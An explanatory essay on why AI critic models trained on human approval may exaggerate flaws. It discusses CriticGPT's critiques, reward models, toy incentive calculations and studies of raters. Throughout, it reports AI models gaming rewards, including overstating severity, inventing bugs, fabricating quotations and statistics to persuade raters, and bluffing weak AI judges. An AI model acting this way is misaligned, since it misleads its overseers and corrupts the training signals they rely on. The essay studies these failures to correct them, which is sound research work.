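# Why AI critics trained on human approval may exaggerate flaws, and how to correct the incentive

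## What an AI critic does and what it means to exaggerate a flaw

An AI critic is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it, then writes a critique describing the answer's apparent flaws. The answer may be a computer program, a summary, a scientific paper or a chatbot's reply, and the person reading the critique usually has to decide how good it is. Critics are particularly useful to AI companies because they train their chatbots on human judgments of quality. When the judges overlook a mistake, the training does nothing to remove it and may encourage it.

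A critic rewarded for winning people's approval may start to exaggerate, reporting flaws that aren't there or making real ones sound worse and more certain than they are. Finding that an AI critic exaggerates wouldn't by itself show that training on approval is the cause, since the critic might also have picked up the habit from human reviews in its training text, or might just be bad at reading code.

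People need help finding flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and gave them to others to criticise, with no time limit. The second group found the hidden flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with suggestions from an AI critic. People also make mistakes when checking facts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to verify single sentences written by Google's Gemini. They could use the whole web, and on average they got 75.1% of the verdicts right. Scientists miss flaws when reviewing papers, too. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers, human reviews caught 31% of a pooled list of critical flaws, and the best AI reviewer caught 64%. Finding mistakes gets harder as chatbots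 improve, because the remaining mistakes are subtler. OpenAI gives this as its reason for building its own critic, CriticGPT, in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

A critic that is often wrong can still help if checking a reported flaw takes less skill and effort than finding one. Saunders and colleagues rely on this assumption. It holds well for a complaint like "line 12 divides by zero" but much less well for an obscure claim about how a library behaves.

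### Training a critic on human ratings

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people. Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT. This method needs a rater, a person who judges critiques (and often the answers too) during training or evaluation.

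In its simplest form the method goes like this. The critic writes several critiques of the same answer. Raters read them side by side and score them. For most of CriticGPT's training data the raters had planted a bug in the program beforehand, so they knew at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so the researchers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each critique a number r, and in the usual recipe the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers critique A to critique B:

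P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two critiques score equally, the rater is predicted to be equally likely to pick either one, and if A scores 2 points higher, to pick A about 88% of the time. Once these predictions fit the raters' choices well enough, training can continue without the raters. The critic writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the critic to make high-scoring critiques more likely.

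The result is an approval reward, a training signal that rises when raters accept a critique or rate it highly, whether or not the critique is true. Truth affects this reward only through the raters' judgments. If they check each claim and mark down the false ones, the critic is rewarded for being right, but if they can't or don't check, it is rewarded for whatever persuaded them. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the preference data. The training signal still comes from the same source.

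### Four faults that look alike

"The critic exaggerates" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The crudest fault is the hallucinated bug, a reported flaw that does not exist. A nitpick is a true criticism that is too minor to be useful. A single nitpick doesn't exaggerate anything, but a critique padded with them makes an answer look worse than it is. Severity inflation means describing a real flaw as more serious than it is. Detecting it requires a reference severity, a rating of the flaw's seriousness by someone other than the critic. Overconfidence means sounding more certain than the critic's accuracy justifies. A critic that writes "this will crash" should be right nearly every time, and if it is right only six times in ten, it should write "this may crash" instead.

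Seriousness and certainty are easy to confuse because alarming language tends to convey both. Tools that scan code for known mistakes rate them separately. CodeQL's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, the documentation for one such check, lists a security severity of 9.3 out of 10 and a precision of "medium". A programmer who sees both ratings knows that the problem would be serious if real, but that the warning may well be false.

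The form that CriticGPT's raters filled in covered these faults unevenly. It had separate questions about nitpicks and about what it called a "FAKE PROBLEM". Raters also recorded whether the critique caught the known bug, whether it missed anything severe, how concise it was and how good it was overall. The form had no question about whether the critique judged a flaw's severity correctly or sounded too sure. Those faults could still lower the overall rating, since OpenAI told raters to favour accurate critiques, but nobody recorded them separately.

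The two standard measures of a critic are precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of real flaws that the critic reports. Suppose a program has five bugs, and a critic reports eight bugs, of which four are real. Its precision is 4/8, or 50%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. A critic that reports only two bugs, both real, has 100% precision and 40% recall. Raising one measure tends to lower the other, because a longer list of complaints is likely to include more real bugs but also more false ones.

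Hallucinated bugs lower precision, but nitpicks don't, because they are true, unless whoever does the counting excludes them. If the first critic had called all four of its real bugs catastrophic when three were cosmetic, neither number would change. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI code reviewers, counts the known defects a reviewer finds separately from the share of its comments that are useful, which can include style suggestions. Of the comments made by Google's Gemini Code Assist, 78.0% were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

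### One critique, comment by comment

One of the CriticGPT critiques that McAleese and colleagues print in their paper's appendix shows most of these faults in a dozen lines. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses anything outside a directory called /safedir. It comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), for which Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave it to 47 programmers. Only 12% of those with an AI assistant and 29% of those without one wrote a secure answer.

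The answer under review, written by GPT-4, converts the requested path to its full form, then checks whether the text of that path starts with "/safedir". If so, it opens the file for reading.

CriticGPT's first comment is that this check is insecure because users could get around it with symlinks or similarly named directories. Both points are correct. A path such as /safedir_private/salaries.txt also starts with "/safedir", so the function would open it. A symlink is a shortcut to another place in the file system, so one inside /safedir can lead to a file outside it. GPT-4's code tidies up the text of the path but doesn't follow symlinks, which Python's documentation gives a different function for, *os.path.realpath*. Under the marking scheme that Perry and colleagues wrote before CriticGPT existed, an answer is secure only if it stops both symlinks and the use of ".." to climb out of a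 directory. GPT-4's answer stops only the use of "..".

The similar-name problem also occurs in real software. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40256 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, the translation tool Weblate used the same kind of check, and a path in "repo_outside" could pass for one in "repo". OSV's *CVE-2026-40256* (2026) lists the severity as 5.0 out of 10, or medium, well below CodeQL's 9.3 for the general pattern. The gap shows that a reference severity depends on what an attacker could reach in the particular program. CriticGPT only called the check "insecure", which seems about right for either score. If the comment has a weakness, it is the suggested repair. The function it recommends by name, commonpath, compares whole directory names and so fixes the similar-name problem, but it doesn't follow symlinks either.

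The second comment criticizes the code for opening files only for reading, since people might want to write to them. The task never mentions writing, so this is a nitpick at best. CriticGPT then warns against "blindly opening files without a specific mode". This bug is hallucinated, because the code does set a mode, the read-only one that the comment has just criticized. The comment ends by warning of "unintended vulnerabilities", which inflates the severity, because read-only access is the safer choice.

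The third comment, about error handling, combines a real but small flaw with severity inflation. The function catches every kind of unexpected error, prints a message and carries on. A careful reviewer would probably mention this, because the program that called the function then gets nothing back instead of a file. CriticGPT also warns that the printed message could expose sensitive details and that catching errors so broadly can lead to "undefined behavior or security risks". The first warning would matter if strangers could see the output, but nothing in the task suggests that they can. The second is mostly alarmist, because Python's behaviour here is well defined.

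McAleese and colleagues say the problem with these other comments is that the model "does occasionally overstate the severity of issues". They don't give a figure for how often this happens.

Overconfidence is the hardest of the four faults to find in this critique. The second and third comments hedge with "could" and "can", even as they make the problems sound more serious. The closing line comes nearest to overconfidence, where the issues "must be addressed" with no hedge, as if a hole in the security check and a missing write mode were equally certain and equally urgent. A single critique can't establish overconfidence, because it only shows up when someone compares many confident claims with how often they proved right.

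The same appendix reports that another critique, of a program that encrypts messages, contains at least one hallucinated bug, but doesn't identify the comment. CriticGPT's complaint that the program throws away the tag for detecting tampering matches a mistake listed in Perry and colleagues' marking scheme. That leaves the complaint that the programmer imported the encryption library pycryptodome under the wrong name, "Crypto" instead of the preferable "Cryptodome". But pycryptodome does install under the name "Crypto", and "Cryptodome" belongs to a sister package. The comment is partly right, since "Crypto" can clash with the name of an older, insecure library, but few raters would know enough to separate that valid point from the error.

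### What exaggeration costs

The most obvious problem with false reports is the time they take to dismiss. A rater has to read enough of the answer to be sure that the flaw isn't there, and Saunders and colleagues warn that too many invalid critiques would waste their labelers' time. CriticGPT's raters already spent around fifty minutes on each critique they wrote themselves.

Wrong grades do more damage because they are used to train another model. Raters who saw critiques in Saunders and colleagues' experiment gave the model's summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6 without them. The critic could have caused this drop by exposing real flaws or by persuading raters of imaginary ones. The first explanation seems more likely here, because when the people who had written the misleading summaries judged the criticisms of them, they accepted 71% of those made with the critic's help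 and 73% of those made without it. But this critic had learned by imitation and was not rewarded for persuading raters. OpenAI admits that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing a critic's hallucinations.

Some current models often mark down good work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that Mahmud's RTLReview-Bench (2026) gave twelve models pairs of correct and faulty chip designs, and that the models each rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. All but one missed very few of the faulty designs. A similar trade-off appears when a critic advises another model with no rater in between. In *Critique-RL* (2025), rewarding a critic for getting wrong answers corrected made its suggestions more aggressive, which raised the risk that the other model would change a right answer into a wrong one.

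If a rater accepts CriticGPT's second comment and lowers the file-access function's grade for opening files read-only, a chatbot trained on that grade becomes slightly more likely to request write access next time, which would make the function more dangerous. One such grade hardly matters, and scattered errors tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings. But a critic that makes the same complaint about every read-only file pushes all those grades in the same direction, and McAleese and colleagues warn that new, consistent biases like this could make the trained model worse.

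## Why a reward for approval can favour exaggeration

A critic that makes the same complaint about every read-only file must have picked up the habit somewhere. One suspect is the approval reward, which may give alarming criticism better marks than it deserves. The argument has four steps:

1. Raters give more credit for finding a serious flaw than for finding a minor one.
2. Checking how serious a flaw is takes more work than reading a claim that it is serious.
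3. Some overstatements therefore go unnoticed, and each of these earns the credit due to a serious finding.
4. Training makes whatever earns credit more frequent.

If all four hold, a critic that overstates now and then at the start of training will do it often by the end.

It's reasonable for raters to care how serious a flaw is. A critic that finds a hole in a security check deserves more credit than one that finds a typo. Saunders and colleagues applied the same preference in one of their measurements, counting an answer as poor if a person judged any criticism of it both valid and severe.

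The second step is less obvious, because the case for AI critics assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. That assumption is about whether the flaw exists, not how serious it is. A rater can confirm in a minute that the file-access function prints its error messages, but not that strangers could read them. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because of a related worry, that raters would struggle to validate "obscure claims" in free-form critiques.

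The best evidence for the fourth step comes from models that write answers rather than critiques. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write programs and rewarded it whenever a program passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward to imitate their human raters, who typically tried only two or three simple tests. After training, the raters' approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were hardly more often correct. Like passing those two tests, using the word "critical" in a critique could look like quality to a person in a hurry.

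Saunders and colleagues made part of the argument in 2022, when they warned that misleading critiques of good answers might be "indistinguishable from good critiques of poor outputs". They thought their own critic was unlikely to write anything that no human labeler would have written, because it learned by imitation, but reinforcement learning removes that safeguard. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) comes closest to stating the whole argument. The team trained a critic to persuade an AI judge, and concluded that exploiting the judge's weaknesses is "probably the default result" unless something restrains the players.

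### An incentive without an intention

A critic can have an incentive to exaggerate without scheming or even reasoning about rewards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal "locally increases the probability of that behavior".

Suppose a critic writes two critiques of the same program, describing the same flaw as one that "could produce confusing output" in the first and "could corrupt user data" in the second. The difference in wording may be accidental. If the reward model scores the second critique higher, training makes that kind of wording slightly more likely, and after thousands of such adjustments the critic routinely writes about corrupted data. This can happen only if the critic sometimes overstates flaws to begin with, because the reward can only strengthen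 behaviour that already occurs.

Under such a reward, asking the critic to be honest may not help much. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a Gemini model both solved maths problems and criticised the solutions. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the solution was right, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers called the critic an "Honest Broker" in its instructions and told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the outcome. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, and it mainly either pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped or picked at ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. When the researchers instead told the critic to make the strongest case it could against the solution,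 it ended up behaving the same way.

### When exaggeration pays

Whether overstating a flaw earns a critic more reward depends on how often raters notice the overstatement and how they respond when they do. A toy model with invented numbers shows how these two factors interact.

A critic has found a real but minor flaw. If it calls the flaw minor, it earns 0.4. If it calls the flaw critical, it earns 0.9 when the rater doesn't notice the overstatement and loses 0.5 when the rater does. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that the rater notices. On average, exaggeration then earns

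0.9(1 − d) − 0.5d = 0.9 − 1.4d

which is more than 0.4 whenever d is below 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36. With these numbers, raters who catch a third of all overstatements still leave the critic better off exaggerating, while raters who catch half of them don't.

More generally, if an honest report earns h, an unnoticed overstatement earns u and a noticed one loses p, exaggeration pays when

d < (u − h) / (u + p)

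Changing one number at a time shows what moves this threshold.

| Case | Honest report | Overstatement, unnoticed | Overstatement, noticed | Exaggeration pays when d is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.36 |
| Heavier penalty | 0.4 | 0.9 | −2.0 | 0.17 |
| No penalty | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Partial credit, because the flaw is real | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0.71 |
| Minor findings earn more | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.14 |
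| Minor findings earn almost nothing | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.57 |
| Invented flaw in a clean answer, where honesty earns nothing | 0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.64 |

The partial-credit case is probably the most realistic for severity inflation. A rater who recognises that "critical" overstates a flaw still knows the flaw is real, and may well give the critic some credit for finding it. If that credit reaches 0.4, the same as for an honest report, exaggeration has a higher expected reward than honesty at any detection rate below 100%.

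Giving a higher reward for honest minor findings lowers the threshold, but at 0.7 each, a critic could build up a high total by reporting many nitpicks. On the clean answer, an honest critic has no flaws to report, so unless raters give credit for "I found no problems", almost any invented flaw they accept increases the critic's reward.

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in much the same way in 1968, weighing the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. Agarwal and colleagues apply his reasoning to language models. On this reasoning, a heavy penalty can make up for infrequent detection. This works only up to a point, because raters sometimes mistake an accurate criticism for an exaggeration, and a heavy penalty then teaches the critic not to report serious flaws.

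The toy model leaves out at least two things, and both make matters worse.

Detection rates differ from claim to claim. Say that half of a critic's overstatements are easy to check, with d at 0.9, and half are hard, with d at 0.1. The average detection rate is 0.5, which looks safe. But the average reward is −0.36 for the easy ones and 0.76 for the hard ones, so training would eliminate the easy ones and encourage the hard ones. Raters would then catch only a tenth of the overstatements, even if they were as careful as before. Something similar happened to the programs Wen and colleagues studied. After training, the model made fewer of the common errors that people typically check for, and its programs became harder to read.

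The other is the reward model, which may be unable to distinguish a justified "critical" from an overstated one even when raters can. Suppose 70% of the claims labelled critical are true and score 0.9, while raters notice 60% of the overstated ones. By the formula, an overstated claim then scores 0.06 on average, well below the 0.4 for honesty. But a reward model that can't distinguish the two gives every "critical" claim the same average score, about 0.65, so exaggeration is rewarded more than honesty. Fresh ratings would eventually correct this, but with these numbers only after more than half of the "critical" claims were overstated.

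Kenton and colleagues in effect ran a rough test of the detection threshold by weakening their judge. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems by itself. The critic began to rely mostly on bluffing. It routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. The result fits the model well, but the judge was an AI, the tasks were maths, and the critic was rewarded for getting solutions rejected, which isn't quite the same as getting its critiques approved.

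The critic's presence can itself lower the detection rate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one's answers. In two pairs, the judge checked answers far less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of verifying it. In the other three, the judge did verify, and the critic helped it reject wrong answers without making it reject many more correct ones. The critics were not trained to win, so the study shows only that some judges give critics an opportunity to exaggerate, not that critics would learn to use it.

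### Different kinds of approval

"Approval" can refer to different signals. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) notes that industry studies of AI code review differ mainly in what they treat as evidence that a comment was useful. Some measure whether human reviewers passed the comment on to the code's author, while others measure how the developer responded or whether the code changed afterwards. Training a critic on each of these signals would favour a different sort of exaggeration.

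CriticGPT's raters compared whole critiques, usually three from models and one made from the rater's own description of the planted bug. McAleese and colleagues point out that such comparisons are difficult when, for example, one critique describes a serious bug correctly but also makes a false claim, and another raises only two minor quibbles. Many raters would reasonably prefer the first, but the reward then goes to the whole text, so training strengthens the false claim along with the true one. Comparing whole critiques therefore tends to favour hallucinated bugs and inflated warnings that appear alongside accurate reports of serious bugs. CriticGPT's critique of the file-access function would probably win because of its first comment, whatever the rater thought of the other two.

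Rating each comment separately stops good comments from raising the score of bad ones, but it favours comments that are easy to agree with. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a six-week trial of an AI reviewer called RevMate at two organisations. People accepted about 18% of its comments on refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does, but only about 5% of its comments on how the code functioned. The functional comments may have been wrong more often, and the refactoring comments weren't necessarily nitpicks. Still, a critic rewarded for each accepted comment would soon learn to focus on refactoring. If rejected comments carried no penalty, it would also learn to make a great many comments.

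Some products already learn from signals of this kind. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced in *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* that its reviewer Bugbot turns people's reactions and replies to comments into rules for future reviews. Bugbot keeps the rules that gather support and drops those that stop being useful. The rules are extra instructions and don't change the underlying model, but they can still favour whatever people like to see.

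A change to the code seems to be better evidence of a real flaw than approval is, since developers don't usually rewrite code without a reason. Cursor also has Bugbot learn from whether the developer acted on its report. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) describes an AI code reviewer at ByteDance and reports its Outdated Rate, the percentage of flagged lines that developers later modify. ByteDance's engineers remove rules that produce accurate comments nobody acts on, so this signal can directly discourage nitpicks.

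But rewarding a critic for code changes favours false alarms that are quicker to obey than to refute. Suppose a critic warns that a value might be missing when the program needs it. Adding a check takes a minute, while proving that the value can never be missing might take an hour. A busy developer adds the check, and the critic gets credit for a bug that never existed. Frightening language probably makes developers more likely to comply. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) makes the more general point that adoption and resolution rates record events in a workflow, and need further validation before anyone treats them as evidence of real repairs. One of its examples is a deployment at the company Beko, where people resolved 73.8% of the automated comments.

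When researchers know the right answer, they can reward the critic only for changes that help, but the critic's behaviour still depends on the exact reward. *Critique-RL* compared several such rewards on school maths problems, with a second model revising its answer after reading the critique. One reward gave 1 point if the revised answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, which made the critic too cautious. Another gave 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one but only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. This made the critic aggressive and put correct answers at risk.

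A simple calculation suggests why. Fixing a wrong answer gains 1 point under both rewards, but spoiling a right answer loses 1 point under the first and only 0.2 under the second. Suppose that a complaint is as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one, and that silence changes nothing. Under the first reward, complaining then raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely wrong than right. Under the second, it does so whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds one in six.

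The last kind of reward is how much the rater changes the answer's grade after reading the critique. If only a lower grade counts, this is the most direct reward for severity inflation, because a critical flaw lowers the grade more than a small one does. It also gives nothing to a critic that reports no flaws.

Kenton and colleagues used a similar reward, based on the share of the judge's votes. Complaints about the wording of a problem rarely won a majority of the standard judge's votes, but they sometimes won a few, which still earned some reward. Length also helped. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers then limited critiques to at most 150 words, but the critic still used bold type and emphatic language.

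They also tried rewarding a critic for moving the judge towards the correct verdict. This is much closer to what people want from a critic, but the critic learned slowly. The model doesn't seem to have lacked the ability, since it learned to sort right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded only for that. The team suspects that the judge was either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to sway.

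### What could reverse the incentive

The argument's weakest point is that it treats raters as passive. OpenAI told CriticGPT's raters to favour accurate and concise critiques and to avoid nitpicks, and had more experienced colleagues review a median of 14% of each rater's tasks. In the toy model, an instruction like this changes what raters do once they notice a fault, but doesn't by itself make them notice more faults. It may be enough to discourage nitpicks, because a rater can usually see that a complaint is trivial. Exaggerated severity is harder to correct this way, because a rater who doesn't know whether an error message could leak passwords has no basis for marking down the claim that it could.

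Raters may also dislike alarmism. If the word "critical" makes a rater suspicious, an unnoticed overstatement might get a reward of 0.3 instead of 0.9, and then exaggeration wouldn't increase the critic's reward even if nobody ever detected it. The incentive would instead be to call critical flaws minor, which is little better. This reaction seems most likely in people who have used the same tool for months and remember its false alarms. CriticGPT's raters couldn't develop this kind of distrust, because OpenAI didn't tell them which model or person had written each critique.

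The strongest protection is probably for raters to know the true flaw before they start, as CriticGPT's raters usually did. Someone who has planted and explained a bug knows roughly how much it matters, so the detection rate for overstatements about that bug should be close to 1. McAleese and colleagues also found that raters agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug.

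But this only covers the planted bug. If the planted bug had been the faulty path check in the file-access function, the rater could have confirmed CriticGPT's first comment at a glance, but would still have had to judge alone whether opening files read-only was a problem. A critic could learn to describe the kinds of bugs that people plant accurately and still exaggerate everything else.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) suggests a substitute for answers with no known flaw. It studies AI judges and recommends that a judge commit to its own answer before using the one it has to assess. Similarly, a human rater could write down the flaws and their seriousness before reading the critique. The rater could then compare the critique with these notes, but would have no independent view of how serious a flaw was if they had missed it. Writing the notes would also take up much of the time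 that the critic was supposed to save.

### What the argument predicts

If approval training encourages exaggeration, a critic should overstate flaws more often after the training than before it, when tested on the same answers. If the rate stays the same, the exaggeration has another source, and changing the reward may not fix it.

The increase should also be larger for claims that are hard to check, such as how much damage an attacker could do, than for claims that a quick test would settle. A critic that becomes equally unreliable about both probably has a more ordinary problem understanding code. When an answer has no flaws, a critic trained on approval should become less willing to say that it found none, unless raters give proper credit for saying so.

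Researchers could test the cause by training two copies of the same critic, one on ratings from people who know the true flaws and their severity, and one on ratings from people who don't. The second copy should exaggerate more. If it were just as accurate about severity as the first, that would be strong evidence against the argument, at least for the raters and tasks in the experiment. Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more precise, but that doesn't settle the question, because its raters already knew the planted bug and such raters are the hardest for a critic to fool.

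## Whether raters notice and reward exaggerated criticism

Most people who read a critique don't already know what is wrong with the answer. The argument that approval rewards may encourage exaggeration depends on whether these people notice when a flaw is overstated and, if they don't, whether the overstatement leads them to rate the critique higher.

### What people accept from a critic

Saunders and colleagues came closest to measuring how often people accept bad criticism. Each of their labelers read a long passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, then listed as many flaws in the summary as they could find. They marked each flaw's severity, from minor to critical, and graded the summary out of 7. For every summary, one labeler worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques from the AI critic, each with a predicted helpfulness score. Labelers who saw critiques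 could copy them into their own lists with one click and edit them there. They left about 85% of the copied critiques unedited.

With the critic's help, labelers recorded more flaws at every severity level, and the increase was largest for minor ones. The share of model-written summaries in which they found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%, which is consistent with the drop in the average grade from 5.6 to 4.9.

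The researchers worried that labelers who saw so many critiques were accepting some invalid ones. When they checked, the people who had written the misleading summaries accepted 71% of the criticisms made with the critic's help and 73% of those made without it, so the critic hardly changed the proportion of bad criticism.

The critic's help did increase the number of criticisms. Labelers recorded 0.96 valid criticisms per summary with help and 0.62 without. Dividing these by the shares of criticisms that were valid (0.71 and 0.73) gives totals of about 1.35 and 0.85, so invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The critic's help therefore added roughly one invalid criticism for every two valid ones. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to find flaws, but a reward for every accepted critique would reward the critic for both kinds.

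The check also left out the severity levels, since the authors judged only whether each criticism was valid. If the critic's wording persuaded a labeler to mark a small omission as major, the omission would still have counted as a valid flaw. And the check covered only the summaries with a hidden flaw, whereas the fall from 5.6 to 4.9 happened on the model's own summaries. Invalid criticism may have been more common there, because some of those summaries were probably fine and the setup forced the critic to write a critique even of a perfect summary.

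How an assistant presents its findings also affects how much people trust it. Jain and colleagues gave raters ten versions of an AI fact-checking assistant. Some showed only search results and quotations, while others added the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence. Raters relied too heavily on the versions with verdicts and confidence scores, and when the assistant was wrong, they did worse than raters who had no help. Quotations alone did not cause this problem. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences the assistant was least sure about. It judged 60.5% of these correctly, compared with 71.3% for people working alone, so raters who deferred to it on these sentences were relying on a less accurate judge.

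Many criticisms are more like verdicts than quotations. For example, CriticGPT's warning of "security risks" in a file-access function gave the rater a conclusion but nothing to check it against.

### What happens when a model trains for approval

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic by imitation, so their results can't show what happens when a model is trained to win human approval. Wen and colleagues studied that kind of training in models that write answers. Ten students with Python experience judged programs written before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own test cases, and earned more money for correct judgments. They misjudged 31.3% of the programs from before the training and 45.7% of those from after it, close to the 50% error rate expected from guessing. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the share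 of faulty programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Ninety percent of the students made more mistakes after the training than before, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Laziness doesn't either, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Companies probably can't solve the problem by dismissing careless raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency varied by degree, with no separate group of bad annotators to remove.

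The researchers also rewarded models for actual correctness, which for programs meant passing all the available tests instead of just the two simplest. When these models were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the other models misleading.

A second experiment is more like criticism, because the model had to argue. It read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model that imitated the judgments of people who had no time limit. Even so, after training, raters with three minutes per question accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The model had made up evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the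 made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case the model invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

### From persuasive answers to persuasive critiques

A critic could use most of these techniques, because it too writes arguments about a text that the rater may not have time to read in full. It can invent a quotation or a figure, and Kenton and colleagues' critic did invent quotations when its AI judge was weak. The evidence from programs may transfer less well, partly because the training reward there was a stand-in for human ratings. However, that reward correlated with the students' judgments almost as strongly (0.59) as the students' judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

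There are three differences that matter, and they don't all point the same way.

Raters should catch hallucinated bugs more easily than hidden ones, because a hidden bug could be anywhere in the program, while a critique identifies a specific claim to check. Knowing where to look helps much less with judging a bug's severity, which raters often can't do from the code alone.

A rater who assumes that every program is broken will rarely approve a bad one, which protects against a persuasive answer-writer. But a critic can easily mislead this rater, since each invented bug confirms what they already believed. Instructions such as "be sceptical of the answer" could therefore make exaggerated criticism more successful.

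Wen and colleagues only asked people whether an answer was right or wrong. Severity inflation is an error of degree, so their experiment did not test whether a model trained for approval learns to describe a small problem as a large one.

### Whether a confident tone wins approval

There is much more evidence about overconfidence, although nearly all of it concerns chatbots' answers and not critiques.

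*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A good reward model should still score a hedged right answer above a confident wrong one. But the models picked the right answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average when it was hedged, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6 points. On school maths questions, one model that led a well-known reward model leaderboard preferred the confident wrong answer to the hedged right one almost three times out of four.

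A hedge should count in a wrong answer's favour because it warns the reader. But the leaderboard model preferred the hedged version of a wrong maths answer only 0.7% of the time. Most of the models strongly favoured confident answers on most of the question sets.

The bias seems fairly simple. Fein and colleagues nearly eliminated the penalty by removing one direction, a pattern of internal activity associated with hedging, without changing the models' average accuracy on a general benchmark. A developer who looked for this problem could probably fix it.

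People's own preferences are less consistent. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues searched seven datasets of human preferences for features that predicted which of two answers people chose, after allowing for length. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers won 8 points more often. But in PRISM, where researchers had encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definite opinions won 8 points less often.

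The HH-RLHF figure probably overstates how much raters dislike hedging, because it combines responses that admit doubt with ones that avoid the question. A critic that writes "this may crash" admits doubt but still gives the rater something to check.

Movva and colleagues also measured preferences for something closer to alarmism: answers that took a critical stance and emphasised harms. Reddit users tended to favour these answers, while people in a dataset called Community Alignment tended to reject them. In Community Alignment, answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism won 12 points more often. These people hadn't asked anyone to find faults, so their preferences may not predict how professional raters treat critiques. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, including the kind of coding questions that CriticGPT's raters worked on.

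A more recent dataset suggests that people do prefer confidence, but only slightly. *The State of HUMAINE*, from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, analyzes 49,383 votes by people in the UK and US who talked to two anonymous models and chose the better one. The better-calibrated answer, whose confidence matched its reliability more closely, was slightly less likely to win, with an odds ratio of 0.91. In an otherwise even contest, an answer one standard deviation better calibrated than its rival would win about 48% of the time, compared with about 56% for an answer one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal. Both figures are correlations and depend on a language model's scoring of the conversations.

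The reward models' penalty of more than 20 points looks far larger than this. The comparison is loose, because Fein and colleagues added a blunt disclaimer, while Prolific measured ordinary differences between answers. But if reward models favor confidence more than people do, a critic could learn to sound too sure even when its raters barely mind words like "may" or "might".

A preference for certainty doesn't imply a preference for alarming criticism, though. CriticGPT's exaggerated warnings about the file-access function were hedged, so a reward model that penalizes hedging could even have given them lower scores.

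### Changing the words but not the flaw

The most direct test would be to show raters two descriptions of the same real flaw, one accurate and one overstated, and compare the scores they give. It would need to include both critical and minor flaws, since raters who reward the word "critical" only when it's accurate are rating correctly. No such experiment seems to have been published.

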